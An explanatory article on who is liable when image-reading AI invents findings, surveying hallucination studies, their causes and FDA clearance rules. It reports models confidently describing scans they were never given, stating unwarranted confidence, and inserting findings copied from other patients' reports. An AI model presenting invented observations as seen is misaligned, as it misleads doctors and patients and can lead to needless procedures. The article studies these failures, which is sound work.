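# Who is liable when an image-reading AI describes findings that are not there

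## What is a fabricated finding, and who stands between it and the patient?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read X-rays, CT and MRI scans, tissue slides and skin photographs. Some of these systems at times report a disease, a structure or a detail that the image does not show. Such an error is a fabricated finding, though researchers more often call it a hallucination. When a doctor acts on a fabricated finding and a patient is harmed, the legal question is whether the doctor, the hospital or the company behind the software must pay.

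An invented case shows how a fabricated finding can harm a patient. A 58-year-old woman has a normal chest X-ray before a knee operation. The hospital's AI system drafts a report that describes a 14-millimetre nodule in her upper right lung. A nodule is a small round spot that can be an early cancer. The radiologist, who has many more films to read, signs the draft unchanged. The woman's family doctor reads the signed report and orders a CT scan. The scan shows a faint old scar in roughly the same place, and the doctors, who are looking for a nodule, mistake the scar for it. They do a needle biopsy, which lets air into the space around the lung. The lung collapses, and she spends three days in hospital with a tube in her chest. The laboratory finds scar tissue and no cancer.

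The CT scan is in the story because a real patient would normally have one. The American College of Radiology (ACR) rates which test should come next, and its *Incidentally Detected Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodule* rates a CT scan "usually appropriate" after a chance nodule on a chest X-ray, and a needle biopsy "usually not appropriate". So the CT scan should reveal most invented nodules to be false, though the patient will have had some radiation, some expense and a week of worry. An invented nodule should lead to a biopsy only if there is a second mistake or a coincidence. The injury in the story, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), is common after a lung biopsy. Weinand, du Pisanie and colleagues (2023), in *Pneumothorax after computed tomography-guided lung biopsy*, found some degree of it after 30.9% of 275 procedures. Most patients with a collapsed lung don't need a chest tube. *Development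 and validation of a risk nomogram predicting pneumothorax requiring chest tube* reports that 157 of 2,512 biopsy patients in San Francisco, about 6%, needed one.

The case involves five parties. The developer trained the system and decided what it would describe. The hospital bought it, connected it to the X-ray archive and set the rules for its use. The radiologist, the reading doctor, was the only one of the five who had both the film and the draft in view. The family doctor, the treating doctor, worked from the signed text and could not tell which sentences a machine had written. The patient, who saw none of this, was injured.

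If she sues, she will rely on negligence, product liability or both. Negligence is harm caused by a failure to take proper care, which for a doctor means the care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have taken. Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product legally responsible for the harm the defect causes. How far either applies depends a good deal on what sort of system fabricated the nodule.

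### Three kinds of system

Detection software marks, ranks or classifies a fixed list of abnormalities. It draws a box on the film or moves the film up the queue, but the radiologist still writes the report. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, for example, detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest films. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it 510(k) clearance in September 2026. This clearance allows a device to be sold because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

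A draft-report generator writes the report itself, for a doctor to review, edit and sign. Harrison.ai describes its own in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The software drafts a report from the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's history and earlier reports, and is for investigational use only. Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that a rival product from Aidoc would draft text covering more than 100 findings on chest X-rays. Both products hold the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives their makers closer contact with the agency during review but not permission to sell them.

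DeepHealth's detector and Harrison.ai's drafting software both rest on foundation models, which a developer trains broadly and then adapts to particular tasks. The two kinds of software differ in their output, which is a mark in one case and prose in the other, but some products combine them. One is HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026 according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). It collects findings from whichever AI models a practice has chosen and writes them into the radiologist's own report template. If one of those models mistakes a shadow for a nodule, the mistake can reach the radiologist as a finished sentence.

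General chatbots are the third kind. Their makers sell them for every purpose, and anyone, doctor or patient, can give one a scan. They can also describe a scan they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a skin photograph, 200 times each, without attaching any image. "Normal" and answers without a diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered them, and they included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. The same thing can happen in ordinary use when a photograph of a mole fails to upload and the user, seeing no sign of the failure in the answer, believes that the chatbot has seen it.

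### Why free text can go wrong in more ways

A false positive is a wrong "present" answer to a question fixed in advance, such as "is there a lung nodule?". Detection software produces many of them, often for reasons a radiologist can see at a glance. Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, ran a commercial detector over the chest films of 1,506 patients at a German hospital. It marked nipple shadows, catheters and blood vessels seen end-on as nodules, and the joint surfaces of the shoulder as fractures. In each case the software mislabeled something that was really on the film. A box around a nipple shadow also shows the radiologist where to look, and Kromrey and colleagues note that radiologists seldom make such mistakes themselves.

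An AI that drafts reports isn't limited to a fixed list of findings, and a sentence it writes need not correspond to anything on the film. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a study of how to grade generated reports, counts invented measurements and invented comparisons over time as fabrications, alongside invented diseases. In one of its examples, "opacity present", meaning a hazy patch, becomes a "large 5cm mass". The patch is real, but the size is invented, and the size is what would send the patient to a surgeon. A generated report can also put a real abnormality on the wrong side of the body. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) lists wrong location as one of eight types of error, and grades each error from minor to clinically dangerous. Its example of a dangerous error is a collapsed lung invented on a normal film, because a doctor might treat it with a chest tube.

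Invented comparisons with earlier scans are easy to overlook because they sound like routine radiology. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) shows a generated report that describes fluid around the lung as "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged" in a patient with no earlier scan. The danger is the opposite of that in the biopsy case, because the treating doctor would take "unchanged" to mean that there is no hurry. Models learn to make these comparisons from their training reports, in which radiologists constantly refer to earlier examinations. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43% of an early model's reports cited earlier ones it had never received. After the researchers deleted such sentences from the training reports, these errors almost disappeared, though accuracy on diseases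 fell slightly.

A model can even invent a body part. In 2024 Google's Med-Gemini, a family of research models for medicine, described an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a head CT, an infarct being tissue that has died for lack of blood. The brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery, but no basilar ganglia. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the phrase in a paper with more than 50 authors, and Google at first corrected its blog post without saying so. After Moore objected in public, the company restored the original wording and added a caption. There, Corrado and Barral (2024, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*) call "basilar" a common mis-transcription that the model had learned from its training data, and say that the meaning is unchanged. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told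 The Verge that he thought a hallucination much more likely than a typo. Google is partly right, because the infarct was real and the original radiologist had missed it. But doctors treat problems in the basilar artery very differently from problems in the basal ganglia, and the phrase doesn't make clear which is affected.

That example also shows how hard it can be to establish that a finding is absent. Many studies compare the AI's text with a radiologist's earlier report without going back to the image. The infarct, which the radiologist had left out, would count as a fabrication by that test. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) avoids the word "hallucination" for this reason and refers instead to "discordance" between labels drawn from two reports. A court would face the same difficulty, because a plaintiff who alleges a fabricated finding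 has to show what was in the image, and the signed report may itself be in dispute.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a hallucination. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, a review across several types of scan, include missed findings, which are visible abnormalities the AI fails to report. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, exclude them, arguing that overlooking a lesion is a misreading, while a hallucination is something made up. The narrower definition is more convenient for questions of liability, because a missed finding leaves doctors roughly where they would have been without the software, while a fabricated one gives them a new reason to act.

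Xia and colleagues also describe false findings created by AI that cleans up images rather than interpreting them, for instance by removing noise from PET scans, which show how tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Such software can add a false lesion to the image itself. The obvious safeguard, having a radiologist check the report against the image, then fails because the lesion appears in both.

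Many fabrications do no harm. A draft that expands "unremarkable" into "bones intact, soft tissues normal" has added something, but the addition won't lead to an operation. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked up reports in which researchers had planted errors. The researchers had meant every error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the added findings insignificant. A count of fabrications is therefore a poor measure of how many patients are at risk.

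### What an alarm is worth

Three measures describe how well detection software performs. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of normal cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct, which is what a radiologist looking at an alarm most needs to know.

Suppose a detector for collapsed lungs has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it reads 1,000 films, 20 of which show a collapsed lung. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%).

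| | Lung collapsed | Lung not collapsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 18 / 67, or 27%, so nearly three in four alarms are false. The detector catches 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags only 5% of the other films, but collapsed lungs are so rare in this group that false alarms outnumber true ones. If 200 of the 1,000 films showed a collapsed lung, the same detector would raise 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, and 82% of its alarms would be right.

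Even accurate products can raise mostly false alarms when a disease is rare. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for radiologists, describes a test of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on routine scans of cancer patients. Sensitivity and specificity both exceeded 97%, but only 1.3% of the patients had a clot, and only 36 of the 104 alarms were correct. Developers can trade false alarms against missed findings by choosing how suspicious an image must look before the software raises an alarm. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* reports that only 8.3% of one system's tuberculosis alarms were correct. It attributes this to the rarity of the disease in the patients tested, and adds that the system's thresholds allow more false positives so that it misses little.

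The more findings a system checks for, the more likely it is to report a false one. A system that checks for 100 findings, each with a specificity of 99%, will report an average of one false finding per normal film. If the errors are independent, 63% of normal films will have at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation is only partly possible for free text. Researchers can work out a specificity for "nodule" or "fracture" because they know how many films had none, but no such total exists for basilar ganglia, or for every earlier scan that a draft might wrongly mention.

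### The same error on a slide or a photograph

In the biopsy case, a pathologist corrected the error by examining the tissue and finding a scar. Pathologists now have AI for their slides too. An invented carcinoma on a slide would be more dangerous than an invented nodule on an X-ray. A suspicious X-ray leads to another test, but surgeons and cancer doctors usually act on the pathologist's diagnosis, and the next step may be to remove part of the lung.

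In dermatology the image is often an ordinary photograph, and the fabricated finding might be a melanoma in a harmless mole. Usually a doctor then cuts the mole out and sends it to a pathologist, which leaves the patient with a scar and some anxious days. Dermatology can also have the fewest people between the finding and the patient, because anyone with a phone can photograph a mole and ask a chatbot about it. In that case, no hospital has chosen the software and no reading doctor has compared its answer with the picture. The first professional to hear of the melanoma is the treating doctor, if the patient goes to see one.

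## How often do image-reading systems invent findings, and why?

Published rates of invented findings range from 0.3% of reports, for one commercial draft-report generator, to 89% of answers about normal chest films, for one general model. An expert witness could honestly quote either figure. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers counted as an invention and how they worded their requests to the systems.

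### Six models and 856 chest X-rays

For their *HalluCXR* benchmark, Wang and Li used 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of films and reports from a single hospital. They gave six models three separate requests for each film: describe everything visible, say yes or no to one named finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that might explain the image). This produced 15,408 answers. Two of the models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were commercial products from late 2025. Three were small open models (InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL). The sixth, BiomedCLIP, matches a film to a list of labels instead of writing text. A program searched each answer for 12 abnormalities and compared the result with the film's labels. For every model except GPT-5.1, an AI judge then sorted the errors by type and severity.

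Depending on the model, 61.9% to 82.3% of answers contained a hallucination, but these figures include missed findings as well as fabricated ones. Of the 44,888 errors, 22,560 (50%) were fabricated findings and 13,542 (30%) were missed findings. The rest included faulty reasoning, wrong severity and wrong location. The mix varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash fabricated 6,143 findings and missed 1,061, while BiomedCLIP fabricated 1,794 and missed 2,836.

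The 153 normal films give a cleaner figure because they have no abnormality to miss, so every error the program found there was a fabrication. Each number in the table is the percentage of answers with at least one error. The normal-film column pools all three requests, and the other columns cover all 856 films and include missed findings as well as fabrications.

| Model | Normal films | "Describe all findings" | Yes or no | Differential diagnosis |
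|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6 | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4 | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3 | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 |
| InternVL2 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1 | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 |

The request for a differential diagnosis all but guarantees errors on normal films, because a model that has to list possible diseases will name some, and a program that looks for disease names will count them as errors. Wang and Li acknowledge that the wording may have encouraged speculation. They also report that the AI judge put 51.9% of the errors on normal films in the most dangerous class, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% of those on abnormal films. The same wording may have raised the figure for normal films.

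Yes-or-no questions leave no room for a model to add extra diseases, but two of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, still said yes to nearly anything the researchers named. For the models that write prose, error rates were 55 percentage points lower, on average, on yes-or-no questions than on open description. That difference makes the questions look safer than they are, because the true answer was "yes" to 79% of them. A model that always says yes would be wrong only 21% of the time, which is almost exactly how often Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT were wrong. When Wang and Li gave equal weight to present and absent findings, LLaVA-NeXT scored 50.0%, the same as a coin toss, Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.7%, and GPT-5.1 scored 74.2%.

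Each model was also asked to state its confidence in every answer. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and most of those were wrong (the paper gives the share as 73.6% in one place and 80.2% in another). Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence came closest to its real accuracy, but Wang and Li conclude that doctors can't use any model's stated confidence as a safety check. Answer length was a better warning of errors. Answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters and answers without one averaged 402, partly because a longer answer has more room for errors.

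Wang and Li then let the six models vote on each of the 12 findings. If a single model's mention is enough, the group reports 32.9% of the findings that are absent and misses 12.4% of those that are present. A stricter vote, which weights each model by its past record on that finding, reports only 5.0% of the absent ones, which is the paper's headline 84.8% cut in fabrication. But the group then misses 51.9% of the findings that are present, and 40% of those it reports are still wrong. The baseline also makes the cut look larger, because accepting any single model's mention lets in the false findings of all six.

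### Checking an answer against a report

The study judged the models against labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, so a real finding that the radiologist had left out, like the infarct in the Med-Gemini example, counted as a fabrication. The findings most often counted as fabricated were lung opacity, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart, which are all common and often mild, so some of them were probably real. Two of the paper's co-authors checked 250 of the program's verdicts and mostly agreed with them, which is good evidence that the program applied the labels correctly but little evidence that the labels match the films.

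Radiologists differ widely in what they write down, and the choice of reference report can change which model looks best. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote reference reports in different styles, and radiologists confirmed that the clinical meaning was preserved in 98.8% of 480 pairs. Under one common scoring method, just shortening the remarks on normal anatomy moved one of nine report generators from third place to first. *RadRef* (2026) used a sounder design that did not assume the human report was correct. Two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in both 100 generated reports and the original radiologists' reports on the same films.

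The choice of models also limits Wang and Li's results. The three open models have only six or seven billion parameters each, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. None of the six was built as a commercial product for drafting radiology reports.

### Report generators against radiologists

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had better evidence of what was actually present, because every patient had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray. The 478 patients had come to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital with fever or chest symptoms. Five AI models wrote reports from the X-ray alone. Three chest radiologists graded these reports and the hospital's own, without knowing which was which.

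| Source of report | Median length (words) | Content one X-ray cannot supply | Serious, unacceptable miss | Acceptable with minor edits or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 5 | 0.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 10 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 5.4% | 16.8% | 71.4% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 11.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 12.3% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% |

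Lim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for content that a single frontal X-ray can't supply, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, a side view, the patient's history or a measurement. This definition excludes a pneumonia invented in a clear lung, but errors of that kind show up in the comparison with CT. AIRead reported a lung opacity in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none (29%), and MedGemma reported fluid around the lung in 69 of 276 patients who had none (25%). AIRead's 0.3% hallucination rate comes from the same patients, so a buyer who saw only that figure would badly underestimate how often the product reports findings that aren't there.

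AIRead still made fewer serious misses than the hospital's radiologists, and its reports were rated more acceptable. However, two of the paper's authors are affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The radiologists were also at a disadvantage, because trainees wrote most of the reports until early 2024, and specialists wrote the later ones on top of their usual work during a national doctors' strike. The result therefore supports only the modest claim that a good generator can match doctors working under these conditions on a single film.

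A newer specialist system had fairly similar results. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), radiologists judged 60.7% of generated reports on 135 chest X-rays completely correct, 28.9% correct with minor omissions, and 4.4% completely incorrect. The researchers picked the X-rays to cover many kinds of abnormality, so the figures may not hold in a clinic where most X-rays are normal.

Report generators do worse on CT scans, which contain far more for a model to read. *RadMatch* compared 13 CT generators with a fixed template that declares everything normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the generator made a greater number of significant errors than the template. The generators added between 0.4 and 3.2 significant findings per report that the radiologist's report didn't support, and these outnumbered the real findings they got right. Some of the additions may have been real findings that the radiologist's report omitted.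 But on two of the datasets, between 43% and 69% of the best generator's extra findings would have to be excused for it to match the template. Chest X-ray generators did better, but they beat the template in only 6 of 30 tests.

A system's false-positive rate at one hospital may not hold at another. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on X-rays from American intensive-care patients, American outpatients and a Spanish regional hospital. False-positive rates differed by a statistically significant amount in 23 of 36 comparisons. Some of the difference may come from labelling, since each collection used its own method. A hospital that relies on the developer's figure still takes a risk, which could matter when a court asks whether it took proper care in buying the software.

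### Photographs and slides

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares Harrison.ai's drafting model with general-purpose models. On a wrist X-ray showing a broken scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb, GPT-5.4 described a soft-tissue mass and intact bones, while Google's Gemini described a tumour of the tendon sheath. The company chose the cases, so they illustrate the error but don't show how common it is.

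Measured rates for newer models come from clinical photographs, many of them of skin. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 in November 2026, using 40 pairs of photographs made with an image generator. One photograph in each pair showed a sign of disease, and the other showed the same person with something similar but mostly harmless, such as acne in place of chickenpox or purple nail polish in place of blue fingertips. When shown only the look-alike, Claude Fable 5.1 invented a clinically significant abnormality in 25% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 35% and GPT-6 Astra in 37.5%.

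Banerjee and colleagues then added a real chest X-ray that suggested the disease. The rates rose to 45% for Claude and Gemini and 57.5% for GPT-6 Astra, though the rise for Gemini could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, from the photograph alone, but described it as bruising on the flank when it also had an X-ray that suggested an injury. When the photograph did show the disease that the X-ray suggested, adding the X-ray made all three models miss less and invent somewhat less. Context also helped in one of Harrison.ai's cases, where two general models mistook cancer in the lungs for pneumonia until they had the patient's history.

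These rates come from a deliberately difficult test. The photographs are synthetic, an AI judge scored the answers, and with only 40 pictures in a group, the true rate behind the 37.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 54%. A patient who photographs an ordinary mole would probably face a lower risk of an invented disease. Still, an ordinary blemish that looks a little like something serious is the kind of thing people ask a chatbot about. The *Trick-or-Treat* figures don't apply to software that classifies skin lesions, because that software answers a fixed question.

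In pathology, the available measurements show how well models recognize what is on a slide more than how often they invent findings. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested six leading general models on microscopy and pathology tasks. They scored between 14.1 and 23.8, against 57.1 for specialist models and 82.0 for people. GPT-6 Astra could find and outline cell nuclei accurately, but the models had trouble telling one type of nucleus from another. That distinction can decide whether the diagnosis is cancer. A low score doesn't show how often a model reports a carcinoma in healthy tissue, because a model can also fail by overlooking one.

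Figures from X-rays can't reliably fill the gap. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions and found that performance differed substantially between types of image. Definitions of hallucination also differ. Alshahrani and Behzad point out that researchers have built their lists of hallucination types for one kind of imaging at a time, and that nobody has validated a common list for scans and pathology slides together.

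### Why the models invent findings

A report generator learns by predicting radiologists' reports one word at a time. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* gives the usual formula, in which training minimises the average loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the word the radiologist used. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a word to which the model gave a probability of 50%, and 3.0 for one to which it gave 5%. Any cue that raises p lowers the loss, whether it comes from the image or from wording common in past reports.

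One such cue is how common a finding is. If many training reports mention fluid around the lung, a model can reduce its training error by giving that phrase a fairly high probability on every film. The errors in Wang and Li's study fit this account, since the models over-reported common findings and often missed rare ones, including 75% of fractures and 71% of collapsed lungs. Wang and Li suggest that training collections also contain too many abnormal reports, which would explain the models' errors on normal films, but they didn't test this by retraining a model.

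*RadMatch* has more direct evidence that these systems report some findings out of habit. One CT generator, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had reported it and 49% of those where the radiologist had not, so its reports gave almost no information about whether a patient had the condition. Another, Merlin, stated that the patient had had a hysterectomy in 84% of its reports on one collection of scans, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate.

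Image-reading systems also invent references to earlier scans. Their training data pairs words such as "unchanged" with the current image alone, which cannot show whether anything has changed. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* supplied the earlier scans and the patient's history during training, rather than deleting such words from the reports, so that the model could learn when a comparison has a basis. In tests without any of that material, this training reduced the share of findings sections that referred to change over time from 22.9% to 10.7%. The share fell from 43.8% to 25.8% in the summaries that treating doctors rely on. The researchers counted these references by searching for 33 words and phrases such as "stable" and "new", so the figures will include some legitimate uses.

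Findings from other patients' reports can also end up in the text. Some systems look up films similar to the new one and give the model their reports, a method called retrieval. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 films with LLaVA-1.5, an older general model. Without retrieval, 32% of the generated reports contained a finding that the radiologist's report lacked. The share rose to 80% with three retrieved reports and to 98% with deliberately mismatched ones. In most cases the extra finding was in the retrieved text. With ordinary retrieval this overlap occurred 76% of the time, compared with an estimated 18% by chance.

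In 95% of the reports it wrote with ordinary retrieval, the model copied at least eight consecutive words that came from another patient's report and appeared nowhere in the correct one. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent". Healthy patients were affected most, because the search matched films by anatomy and by how the X-ray was taken much more than by disease. For 24 of the 28 films with no labelled abnormality, it retrieved at least one abnormal report. A similarity cut-off wouldn't have helped, because the closest matches did as much harm as the distant ones. But retrieval also doubled the model's score for identifying diseases correctly, which is why developers are tempted to use it. The study was a small pilot, and a specialist model might copy less.

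The last cause is that a model can produce a fluent answer with little use of the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training permits this. A model that ignores images can come within a certain amount of the best possible training result. That amount is the average information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that the answer to "is there fluid around the lung?" is "no" in 90% of the training examples. The uncertainty about the answer is then 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, and a perfect reading of the image can't improve the result by more than that. A model therefore gains less by learning to use the image when the answers are more predictable.

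Asadi and colleagues, who got Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans that didn't exist, measured how often models describe images they haven't been given. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about missing images, covering 20 medical and non-medical topics. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions common in model testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. On six standard tests of image understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy after the researchers removed the images.

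Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat the leading image-reading models on new questions from the same test, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must have contained clues to the answers, so the result is as much a criticism of the test as of the models. It shows that a high score can't prove a model used the image. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images, and they offer only a hypothesis about the cause, which is that training rewards the shortest route to the right words.

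The same doubt applies to answers a model gives when it has the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that such an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, and so compares it with the model's answer to the same question without the image. A hospital could run a similar check on a draft-report generator by submitting a blank film or another patient's film.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes an attempt to fix the problem by training a model to refuse when the image doesn't support an answer. The training eliminated invented answers to blank images, but some remained when the model received a real image of the right type that was not the one being asked about. In a hospital, this would be another patient's chest film. The training also made the model refuse some questions about good images.

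## What does the FDA test before a system may be sold?

The developer, not the FDA, tests image-reading software, and the agency reviews the results before the product goes on sale. For detection software, the tests measure how often the software is wrong and whether doctors read images more accurately with its help, but no regulation caps the number of false alarms. The FDA hasn't yet decided what the tests should be for draft-report generators.

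### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a developer has to prove. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, describes three routes through review. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the developer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. A low- or moderate-risk device can take the 510(k) route if a similar device, called the predicate, is already on the market. If there is no predicate, the developer can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, the device becomes the first of a new type, and later products can use it as their predicate.

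Nearly all medical AI takes the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's count, lists 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized between April and June 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

Software that marks lung nodules on X-rays belonged to class III, the high-risk class, until the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved it to class II and opened the easier 510(k) route. According to comments by the ACR, one manufacturer petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt several types of radiology AI from part of the 510(k) process, in return for added controls. The current regulations contain no such exemption.

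The tests depend on the device's intended use, meaning the purpose for which the maker sells it. The FDA can infer this purpose from the maker's statements, the product's design and the way the maker distributes it. Two products built on the same model can therefore face different tests. DeepHealth's Chest XRay uses a broadly trained foundation model, but according to Imaging Technology News the product covers only four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs. The company had to supply evidence for those four, whatever else the model might recognize.

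### The rules for radiology software

Four federal regulations, 21 CFR 892.2060 to 892.2090, cover most software that interprets scans. Each regulation places one type of software in class II and lists its "special controls", which are the tests and labelling that every device of that type must have.

| Regulation | What the software does | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Assesses how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | Doctors perform better with it |
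| 892.2070 | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Doctors perform better with it |
| 892.2080 | Alerts doctors to urgent scans without marking a location | Triage works, for example because doctors reach urgent scans sooner |
| 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterizes fractures, lesions or other disease | Doctors detect or diagnose better with it, and it marks the right place |

A standalone test measures the software's accuracy on images for which experts have settled the answer. To show that doctors perform better with the AI, a developer usually runs a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same cases with and without it. The most detailed requirements are in 892.2090. The doctors in the study must match the intended users in training, certification and experience. The test images must resemble the typical patient population, and the developer may add cases only to get enough patients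 from important subgroups.

The FDA requires less evidence for triage software because its mistakes should do less harm. A false alarm moves a normal film up the queue, but the radiologist reads it without a box marking a suspicious spot. The software may not remove films from the queue, so a patient whose finding it misses should have the usual wait. The developer still has to report the software's accuracy, but it doesn't have to show that radiologists read films better with it.

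The label must describe the patients the software is suitable for, how doctors should use it, and the situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality. It must also summarize the test results, with separate figures for relevant subgroups. A hospital can read all this before it buys the software, which may matter if a patient later argues that the hospital chose badly.

None of the four regulations sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. Three require "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures" and give examples, while the triage regulation requires an appropriate measure of clinical effectiveness. This wording lets the developer and the FDA's reviewers choose the measure, and the one they choose can hide a rise in false findings.

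### One clearance in detail

In August 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared VisiRad XR, software from the Denver company Imidex. It marks possible nodules and masses from 6 to 60 millimetres across on chest X-rays, a range that includes the 14-millimetre nodule in the biopsy case.

Imidex first tested the software alone, on films from a national lung-screening trial in current and former heavy smokers and from two emergency departments in Montana and Colorado. The software had a sensitivity of 83% and made an average of 1.5 false marks per film.

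Imidex then ran a reader study at two sites, each with 12 radiologists and 300 films. The radiologists read each film twice in a row, first without the software and then with its marks.

| Change with the software | Both sites | Site I | Site II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.018 |
| Sensitivity (percentage points) | +7.6 | +9.7 | +5.3 |
| Specificity (percentage points) | −8.6 | −11.4 | −6.0 |

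Imidex's main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a film with a nodule than to a film without one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. This measure can rise while specificity falls, because it reflects how well readers rank the films, not how many normal films they call abnormal. The study met its goal even though radiologists using the software reported more nodules that weren't there.

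Whether that is a good trade depends on how common nodules are. If 20 of 1,000 patients have one, radiologists would find 1.5 more nodules because of the higher sensitivity and report false nodules in 84 more patients because of the lower specificity, or about 55 for each additional real one. If 500 of the 1,000 had a nodule, they would find 38 more real nodules and report 43 more false ones. The first calculation may make the software look worse than it is. Radiologists in a study know they are looking for nodules and that no patient will have a CT scan because of their answer, so they may mark doubtful spots they would ignore at work.

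The radiologists must have rejected most of the false marks, because their specificity would have fallen sharply if they had accepted 1.5 per film, though Imidex measured that rate on a different set of films. An average like this doesn't show how doctors react when the software is badly wrong about a particular patient. Other researchers have tested that by planting errors.

Under Imidex's statement of intended use, doctors may turn to the software only once they have read the film themselves. Imidex doesn't offer it as a substitute for a radiologist's review, or as a way to sort films by urgency or to make or confirm a diagnosis. The marked copy of the film sits behind the original on the radiologist's screen. The study didn't test what happens when a radiologist opens the marked copy first, so its evidence doesn't apply to that use. A draft-report generator reverses the intended order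 by design, because the radiologist starts from a finished text.

Imidex named a Samsung nodule detector as its predicate. According to Imidex, Samsung's summary included no reader results, so Imidex based part of its case for equivalence on Samsung's own predicate, a Riverain product. Readers using that product had also improved on the area under the curve.

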